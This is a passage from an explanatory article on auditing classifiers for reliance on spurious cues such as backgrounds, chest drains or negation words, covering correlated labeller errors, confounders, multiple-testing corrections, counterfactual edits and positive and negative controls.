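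Response length and the order of the options are plausible shared cues. *JABER* (2026) lists both among the things that influence language models as judges. To show that a classifier and a labeller share one of these cues, somebody would have to change it and check whether both answers change.

### Using independent labellers

One remedy is to use a labeller whose mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, but a model from another company may not be independent enough. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40). *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found that mixing model families did not make errors independent when the models received the same prompt.

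Adding labellers helps less than one would expect. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a group of n is worth:

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Their main group of ten judges had an average correlation of 0.206, so it was worth about 3.5 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only 1 ÷ 0.206, or about 5. The equivalent number of independent judges describes how precisely the group's average error rate is known, but a majority vote can still be consistently wrong in one direction. If every labeller relies on the water, they may all label the sparrow a waterbird.

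Weaker models' errors were more independent in these tests and correlated at only 0.07 with the leading models' errors, but the weaker models got about a third of the items wrong. Even if its errors were fully independent, such a labeller would repeat about a third of the classifier's mistakes and mark many correct answers as wrong. The auditor needs a labeller that is both accurate and independent, and should measure both on the classifier and data being audited.

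### Checking the items on which everyone agrees

To measure this, the auditor needs experts to label a small sample that includes items on which the classifier and the audit labels agree. In the first bird example, the 160 hidden errors are among the 950 pictures where the two agree. If the experts saw only the 50 disagreements, they would confirm that the classifier was wrong on all of them, and the audit labels would look perfect.

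Medical researchers call this shortcut "discrepancy analysis", and the review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* advises against it because it gives biased estimates. The problem can get worse as the bias gets stronger. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) warns that once a model has learned to reproduce severe label bias, its disagreement with the labels underestimates that bias.

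If the experts also check 100 random pictures from the 950, they should find about 17 hidden errors, which implies about 160 in all 950. The auditor can then use the experts' labels to repeat the comparison between pictures with and without the cue. If the auditor already suspects a cue, sampling heavily from the agreed pictures where it would mislead both the classifier and the original labellers is more efficient. Pictures labelled "waterbird" with water in the background are one example.

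A formula can sometimes correct the error rates without new labels for every item. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives one for a human labeller with known error rates, but the formula requires the labeller's errors to be independent of the model's among items with the same true answer. That assumption fails when the labeller and the model use the same cue. In simulations, *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* found that all the correction methods it tested performed poorly when the errors were correlated.

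The experts may have the same bias. Hossain and colleagues suggest using about 100 trusted labels to estimate shared errors, but note that a systematic bias in those labels could distort the estimate.

### Hiding the cue or finding the truth another way

An auditor who suspects a cue can hide it from the labeller. For Waterbirds, the auditor could replace each background with plain grey. This wouldn't work for a cue that nobody suspects, and it is difficult when the cue is part of the object, as with gender in a portrait. Removing the background can also remove legitimate information, such as an object that shows how large the bird is.

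Hiding the classifier's answers from the labeller is sensible, but the two can still make the same mistakes. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviews 44 studies of programs that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth. It explains that if the program and the dentist examine the same X-ray, both will miss whatever it doesn't show, even if neither knows the other's answer. In 34 of the studies, the labels came from the same image that the program used or had an unclear origin.

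Biased audit labels may hide many of a classifier's false negatives. One company's software detected 92.3% of lesions when two people had labelled the same X-rays, but 47.9% when specialists had labelled separate three-dimensional scans. The two studies also differed in size and patients, so the labels may explain only part of the gap. In a study of human cadavers, a single digital X-ray revealed 27% of the lesions that researchers confirmed under a microscope. If a dentist sees only that 27%, a program that finds 90% of the lesions the dentist labels, and no others, would find about 24% of the real lesions.

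Labels from another source can remove errors that come from the shared image. For birds, researchers could have caught and identified the bird before someone photographed it. Such records exist for only some pictures, which may not be typical of the rest. The other source can also be imperfect or expensive. The three-dimensional scans in the cadaver study missed about 11% of lesions, and many clinics don't have the scanners.

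Sometimes there is no better source of labels. Programs that predict whether a person will reoffend learn from arrests, because nobody has a complete record of offences. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, calculate how an audit's results would change under different assumptions about the bias in such labels. On two real data sets, even small biases could call the conclusions into question. An auditor of the bird classifier could do the same calculation. With 20 visible false positives on water, the false-positive rate there is 12% if the labels are right, but 40% if the labeller made the same mistake as the classifier in another 80 cases.

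## How can reliance on a cue be told apart from other causes of error?

Suppose a classifier misses waterbirds on land far more often than waterbirds on water. Reliance on the background would produce this pattern, but so could other causes, each of which needs its own check.

| Other cause | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Random label errors | Some "missed waterbirds" are landbirds with the wrong label | Relabel the errors and a sample of the correct predictions |
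| Hard or ambiguous items | Foliage hides many birds on land | Compare pictures in which people find the bird equally hard to identify |
| A rare subgroup | Most of the misses are puffins, and the training data had few | See how the classifier does on puffins at sea and on other waterbirds on land |
| A second property that accompanies the cue | A different camera took most of the pictures on land | Compare pictures from the same camera |
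| Chance | The auditor tried 40 candidate cues | Correct for the number of candidates and test again on new examples |

The test cases in *Domino* cover three causes of an error slice: a subclass that makes up only 1 to 10% of its class in training, a correlation between the class and another property, and a subclass with many label errors. The researchers knew the cause in each case because they had built it in, but an auditor sees only the errors, which can look much the same whatever the cause.

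### Label errors, hard items and rare subgroups

In a skewed audit set, random label errors can look like reliance on the background. Suppose a perfect classifier sorts 1,000 waterbirds, 95% of them on water, and 1,000 landbirds, 95% of them on land. An annotator mislabels a random 2% of each class. About 19 of the 20 landbirds labelled "waterbird" will be on land, and all 20 will be counted as missed waterbirds. The apparent miss rate is 28% on land (19 of 68) and 0.1% on water (1 of 932).

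The false positives mirror this, with a rate of 28% on water and 0.1% on land, so comparing the two kinds of error doesn't show whether the cause is reliance on the background or wrong labels. Looking at the pictures does, because all the "missed waterbirds" are landbirds labeled as waterbirds. In a balanced audit set, the same label errors would give a miss rate of 2% on both backgrounds.

Difficulty is harder to rule out by looking at the examples. One check is to show people the birds with the background hidden, record how often they name the right class, and compare the classifier's errors on pictures that people named correctly about equally often. For text, disagreement between annotators can be used to measure difficulty. ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that Ravuru and Srivastava used to choose their checking model, has 100 annotations per pair.

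A rare subgroup can make a classifier seem to rely on a cue it ignores. Suppose most of the puffins in the audit set stand on grassy clifftops. A classifier that never learned to recognise puffins will miss many waterbirds on land, even if it ignores the background. But it will also miss puffins at sea and recognise gulls in fields, and its false positives should show no link with water.

### Properties that accompany the cue

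A property can be common among errors only because it often occurs with the cue the classifier actually uses. Researchers had found that networks for detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, performed differently on men and women, even after training on equal numbers of each. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) traced most of this gap to chest drains, the tubes that LADDER also identified.

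In one of the two X-ray collections that Olesen and colleagues studied, 23.0% of the men without pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 14.7% of the women. A network that relied on drains to detect pneumothorax would give more false positives for men. Olesen and colleagues confirmed that their networks gave higher pneumothorax probabilities to X-rays with drains, for both sexes and whether or not the patient had the condition. The networks' performance differed between men and women on a test set where drains were as common as in the original data (p < 0.001), but the difference was no longer significant on a test set where drains were equally common in both sexes (p > 0.1).

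A non-significant result doesn't prove that the gap is zero, and balancing often means discarding X-rays, which makes any gap harder to detect. The patients also differed in their other illnesses. Still, the result is good evidence that differences between male and female anatomy don't cause most of the gap.

The same method suggested a new cue for atelectasis, in which part of a lung fails to inflate. Among patients without the condition, 95% of a sample from the worst-performing group had ECG cables on their chests, against 10% in the best-performing group. Among patients with it, the figures were 50% in the worst-performing group and 99% in the best. Both the false positives and the false negatives therefore fit a classifier that treats the cables as a sign of atelectasis. But patients on heart monitors may also be sicker and more likely to have their X-rays taken in bed, so the classifier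 could be relying on something else in the image that tends to appear with the cables.

Balancing works only for properties that somebody has recorded. For example, an auditor who doesn't know which camera took each picture cannot compare pictures from the same camera.

### Chance after many candidates

An auditor who tests 40 unrelated candidate cues at the usual 5% threshold has an 87% chance of finding at least one "significant" link even if none is real. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of chance findings among those the auditor accepts. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k for which:

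p-value at rank k ≤ k × 0.05 ÷ m

The auditor then accepts the k candidates with the smallest p-values. With 40 candidates, the first four limits are 0.00125, 0.0025, 0.00375 and 0.005. If the four smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0019, 0.0031 and 0.012, and every later one is above its limit, the auditor accepts three candidates. Under the stricter Bonferroni correction, which compares every p-value with 0.05 ÷ 40, the auditor would accept only one.

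The procedure needs a full list of candidate cues. Auditors who browse through errors rarely have one, because they may reject dozens of ideas at a glance. In held-out replication, the auditor avoids this problem by searching one half of the audit set, writing down a few promising cues, and testing only those on the other half. A cue with no real link to the errors has a 5% chance of passing in each half and a 0.25% chance of passing in both. The second half also gives a fairer estimate of a cue's effect, because the cues that look strongest in the first half usually look that way partly by luck.

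Pictures of the same patient or the same bird have to stay in the same half, or the second test will partly repeat the first. Replication protects only against chance findings. If one camera took most of the pictures on land, that imbalance will mislead the auditor in both halves.

Ravuru and Srivastava used both safeguards when they looked for text patterns linked to the labels in MNLI. GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and automatic checks and merging left 172. Testing each pattern against three labels took 516 tests, of which about 26 would pass a 5% threshold by chance. They applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to 70% of their 5,000 examples, kept the patterns that were still significant in the other 30%, and then selected the ten with the best combined scores.

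A pattern can pass all these checks and still be supported by very little data. The contrast between "always" and "never" had the highest odds ratio of the ten patterns (10.01), but its reported frequency and precision imply that only about six held-out examples contained it, five of them contradictions. One more example with the pattern that was not a contradiction would have roughly halved the odds ratio.

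### How well do people read errors and explanations?

These checks matter because people often misread groups of errors. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens. They trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs and showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 images that contained many of its misses. Each student saw 12 groups and described where the network did badly, for example on images of broccoli on pizza. Some groups came from the slice-discovery methods Domino and PlaneSpot, and others were random samples of errors.

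Johnson and colleagues then searched for images that matched each description, whether or not the network had misclassified them. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the class as a whole. They found enough images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions. The descriptions were correct 73% of the time for Domino's groups, 49% for PlaneSpot's and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

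Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images in a slice were no more likely to be correct than descriptions of slices overall (60% versus 61%). Three students saw each slice, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the slices.

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022), which introduced PlaneSpot, gives an example of how a group of similar errors can mislead. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A method that searches for errors may return only the other 10%, and a reader will conclude that the classifier always fails on zebras with people. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools look for counter-evidence, such as pictures of zebras with people that the classifier gets right.

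The same 2022 work reports much lower rates of false findings, between 2% and 9% for four methods. But it used networks that classified pictures of simple shapes and were trained to be almost always wrong in certain groups and almost always right elsewhere. Real classifiers make many scattered errors, which a method can gather into a misleading group.

Explanations of a classifier's decisions had similar problems. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted a signal in the training images of one class. The signal was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and the images were of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dogs. To test whether a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and measured how often the prediction switched to the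 class trained with the signal. They called a network spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

The researchers tested three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, lists of influential training examples, and TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept direction. When the researchers knew what to look for, the heatmaps highlighted the tag in networks that relied on it, but they also tended to highlight it in normal networks that ignored it. TCAV could detect the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When the researchers examined only images without the spurious signal, none of the three methods reliably revealed that a network relied on it.

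Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half of these people had trained a model. The table gives the median ratings of the spurious classifiers.

| Explanation | No warning about spurious signals | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 |
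| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but only people who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the classifier. A warning alone did not help, since people who received one without explanations rated the normal classifier lower (a median of 3) than the spurious one.

Both studies predate today's tools, and later work has only partly updated them. In *HiBug2* (2025), four practitioners compared a newer slice-discovery tool with its predecessor. They rated how coherent and useful the groups were, but not whether conclusions drawn from them were correct. Other work relies less on human judgment. Zhang and colleagues avoid sharp boundaries between groups, which are sensitive to noise, by scoring how well each example fits a description. Ravuru and Srivastava test each pattern with an edit.

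### Removing the cue

A counterfactual edit can rule out most other explanations, because it compares the classifier's output on an example with its output on a copy in which the cue has been altered. If the example is a photo of a bird, both versions show the same bird, so neither its species nor how much of it is visible can explain a change in the output. Labeling errors can't explain the change either, because the comparison doesn't use the audit label. The main risk is that the edit changes something besides the cue.

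For each pattern in MNLI, Ravuru and Srivastava did the following:

1. They took examples with the pattern whose true label was the one associated with it, such as contradictions that contain a negation.
2. GPT-4o rewrote each sentence pair to remove the pattern and keep the logical relation.
3. A program checked that the pattern was gone, and a different language model judged the relation without seeing the intended label. GPT-4o could revise a rejected edit using their feedback.
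4. They measured how the edit changed the classifier's probability for the associated label.

Δp = P(associated label | edited pair) − P(associated label | original pair)

A pattern counted as used if the probability fell by more than 3 percentage points on average and a paired t-test gave a p-value below 0.01. A paired test uses the change in probability for each example, so differences between examples add no noise.

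By this standard, BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. For BERT's nine patterns, the average fall in probability ranged from 6.7 to 15.0 points. For example, removing a negation lowered the probability of "contradiction" by an average of 7.9 points over 421 pairs.

The pattern with the odds ratio of about 10 failed the test on both models, but this is weak evidence that they ignore it. The average fall was 7.4 points, larger than for two of the patterns that passed. Only 27 usable pairs were available, and with so few, a test at the 5% level would detect an effect of that size about a third of the time. At the 1% level that Ravuru and Srivastava used, an auditor would need around 120 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting it. The pattern is unconfirmed, but the models may well use it. Ravuru and Srivastava lean towards thinking they don't, because the effect was small relative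 to its variation and its confidence interval included zero, but a real effect could easily give the same result with so few pairs.

A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits, half from MNLI and half from the toxicity data set CivilComments, and found that 94 kept the correct label. Of the 50 MNLI edits, 5 did not, typically because a word such as "never" had become "rarely". This change weakens a contradiction, so even a perfect classifier should give it a lower probability. If 10% of the edits did this and each lowered the probability by 50 percentage points, they would account for 5 points of the average fall, which is most of the effect for the weakest patterns.

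Comparing BERT with RoBERTa partly checks whether the edits changed the sentences' meaning. Both models received the same edited sentences, and for three patterns RoBERTa's probabilities changed by less than 3 points while BERT's fell by 6.7 to 10.1 points. A large shift in meaning should have affected both models.

An edit can also remove too little. For example, GPT-4o edited a claim that no temples in Nepal have the pagoda form "because no one knows" the style. The new version was that temples "cannot" have this form because the style is "unknown". The program counted the negation as removed because "cannot" isn't on its list of negations. If "cannot" affects BERT's predictions as "no" does, edits like this make BERT's reliance on negation look smaller than it is.

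The test can also fail to confirm a suspected cue, as it did for the sentiment words in IMDB. It confirmed none of the five patterns tested in SST-2, a collection of short extracts from film reviews, where the average change was only 0.26 points. These extracts average 19 tokens, so long surrounding text can't have hidden the effect of the edits, though this result too comes from a single training run.

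### When one edit removes several cues

The edit to the sentences about Nepal removed four of the ten patterns at once, because "no" in the second sentence counted towards several of them. When several patterns in an example favoured the same label, Ravuru and Srivastava usually removed them all together and credited each one with the whole fall in that label's probability. Suppose a negation adds 6 points to the probability of "contradiction" and a contrast between "all" and "no" adds 4. An edit that removes both lowers the probability by 10 points, so each pattern appears to add 10.

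The measured fall is therefore an upper limit on what each pattern contributes, but only if everything the edit changes favours the same label. If the edit also removed something that had counted 5 points against "contradiction", the fall would be 5 points, less than the 6 points the negation contributes.

On CivilComments, removing interjections together with other patterns lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 24.3 points, but removing only the interjections had no significant effect (p = 0.068). To find out what one cue contributes, the auditor therefore has to remove it alone. That test can still miss reliance if another cue is enough to keep the answer the same, so it helps to also remove the cues together.

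The largest fall in CivilComments, 66.8 points, came from removing words such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, so although removing these words can show that BERT relies on them, a person has to decide whether that is a fault.

### Testing the audit on classifiers with known answers

An audit can be wrong, and running it on classifiers for which the answer is known can reveal this. A positive control is a classifier trained to use a particular feature, which the audit should find, and a negative control is a classifier with nothing to find. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) used both controls to test an audit of skin-cancer classifiers.

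Researchers trained an image generator with seven adjustable inputs, one for each of seven features that dermatologists look for in a skin lesion. They raised one input from 0 to 1, held the others fixed and measured how the classifier's raw score changed. A positive control passed only if the input for its feature produced the largest significant increase in at least three of four sets of starting values. The researchers wrote this rule into the code before running the test.

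They first trained one control to separate the quarter of images with the most pigmentation from the quarter with the least, and another to do the same for blue-whitish veil, a hazy patch over a lesion. The pigmentation control passed with all four sets, but the veil control failed with all of them, which made the audit invalid by their own rule.

The failure was largely due to the control. Almost no images have a veil, so the two quarters hardly differed in veil but differed much more in blood vessels and pigment network, which a classifier could learn instead. In the audit, the blood-vessel and pigmentation dials each raised the score by 4.9, while the veil dial raised it by 1.2. The audit may therefore have described the classifier more accurately than the classifier's intended target did, though the veil dial also worked poorly. TCAV passed this control only because its examples of veil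 came from the same labels and shared their confounding.

Rahman and colleagues then built matched controls for the four features whose dials worked best. They paired each image that scored high on a feature with one that scored low on it but had similar scores on the other six features and the same melanoma label. All 16 classifiers trained on these pairs passed, and TCAV found the right feature in 11 of them. Because the four classifiers for each feature shared the same pairs, the 16 passes are closer to four independent successes than to 16.

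The labels for these pairs came from the same model that labelled the generator's training images, so that model's mistakes could have affected both the dials and the controls. With labels from a second model, all 12 controls for three of the features passed. The fourth feature, regression structures, had too few pairs to test. Rahman and colleagues designed the matched controls after the first rule failed, but they set each new rule before running its test.

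As negative controls, researchers trained 18 classifiers on shuffled melanoma labels. Their significance test still found a positive effect in 13% of the combinations of classifier, dial and starting values, and the rule for positive controls would have accepted four of the 18 classifiers as pigmentation detectors. Because a significant effect was not enough to show reliance on a cue, they also compared its size with the effects in the shuffled classifiers. After adjustment for the spread of each classifier's scores, the pigmentation dial had an average effect of 1.01 on six real melanoma classifiers and 0.23 on the shuffled ones.

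Even this result can't be attributed to pigmentation alone, because turning up the pigmentation dial changed the measured veil more than the measured pigmentation. Further analysis suggested that the veil accounted for only a small part of the effect, but most of the variation in the classifiers' responses remained unexplained.

An auditor who reads errors can use the same kind of controls by training one small classifier on pictures where a planted cue is linked to the class and another on pictures where it is not, then running the full procedure on both without knowing which is which. If they conclude that the second classifier relies on the cue, their threshold is too low. Suppressing random concepts served a similar purpose for the method that ranks concepts inside a network.

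### What a finding should contain

A finding should name the cue precisely enough for another person to mark it in the images, and state which answer it makes more likely. In the worked example, the finding could be "Open water behind the bird makes the classifier more likely to answer 'waterbird'." The finding should also give the error rates for all four combinations of class and cue, with counts and 95% confidence intervals.

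| | Water | Land |
|---|---|---|
| **Waterbirds missed** | 5 of 250: 2% (0.9–4.6%) | 100 of 250: 40% (34–46%) |
| **Landbirds labelled "waterbird"** | 100 of 250: 40% (34–46%) | 5 of 250: 2% (0.9–4.6%) |

The auditor should also report how many other cues they tried, and whether these counts come from the examples that suggested the cue or from new ones.

The last part is an intervention. For example, the auditor might replace the water behind 200 waterbirds with forest and find that the probability of "waterbird" falls by 31 percentage points on average (95% interval 26 to 36) and 76 answers change. As a control, they replace the water with different water, and 4 answers change. They should also put landbirds in front of water to test whether adding the cue is enough to change the answer, since removing it tests only whether the classifier needed it. If no intervention is possible, the auditor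 can report that the errors are linked to the background, but should call the classifier's reliance on it a suspicion.
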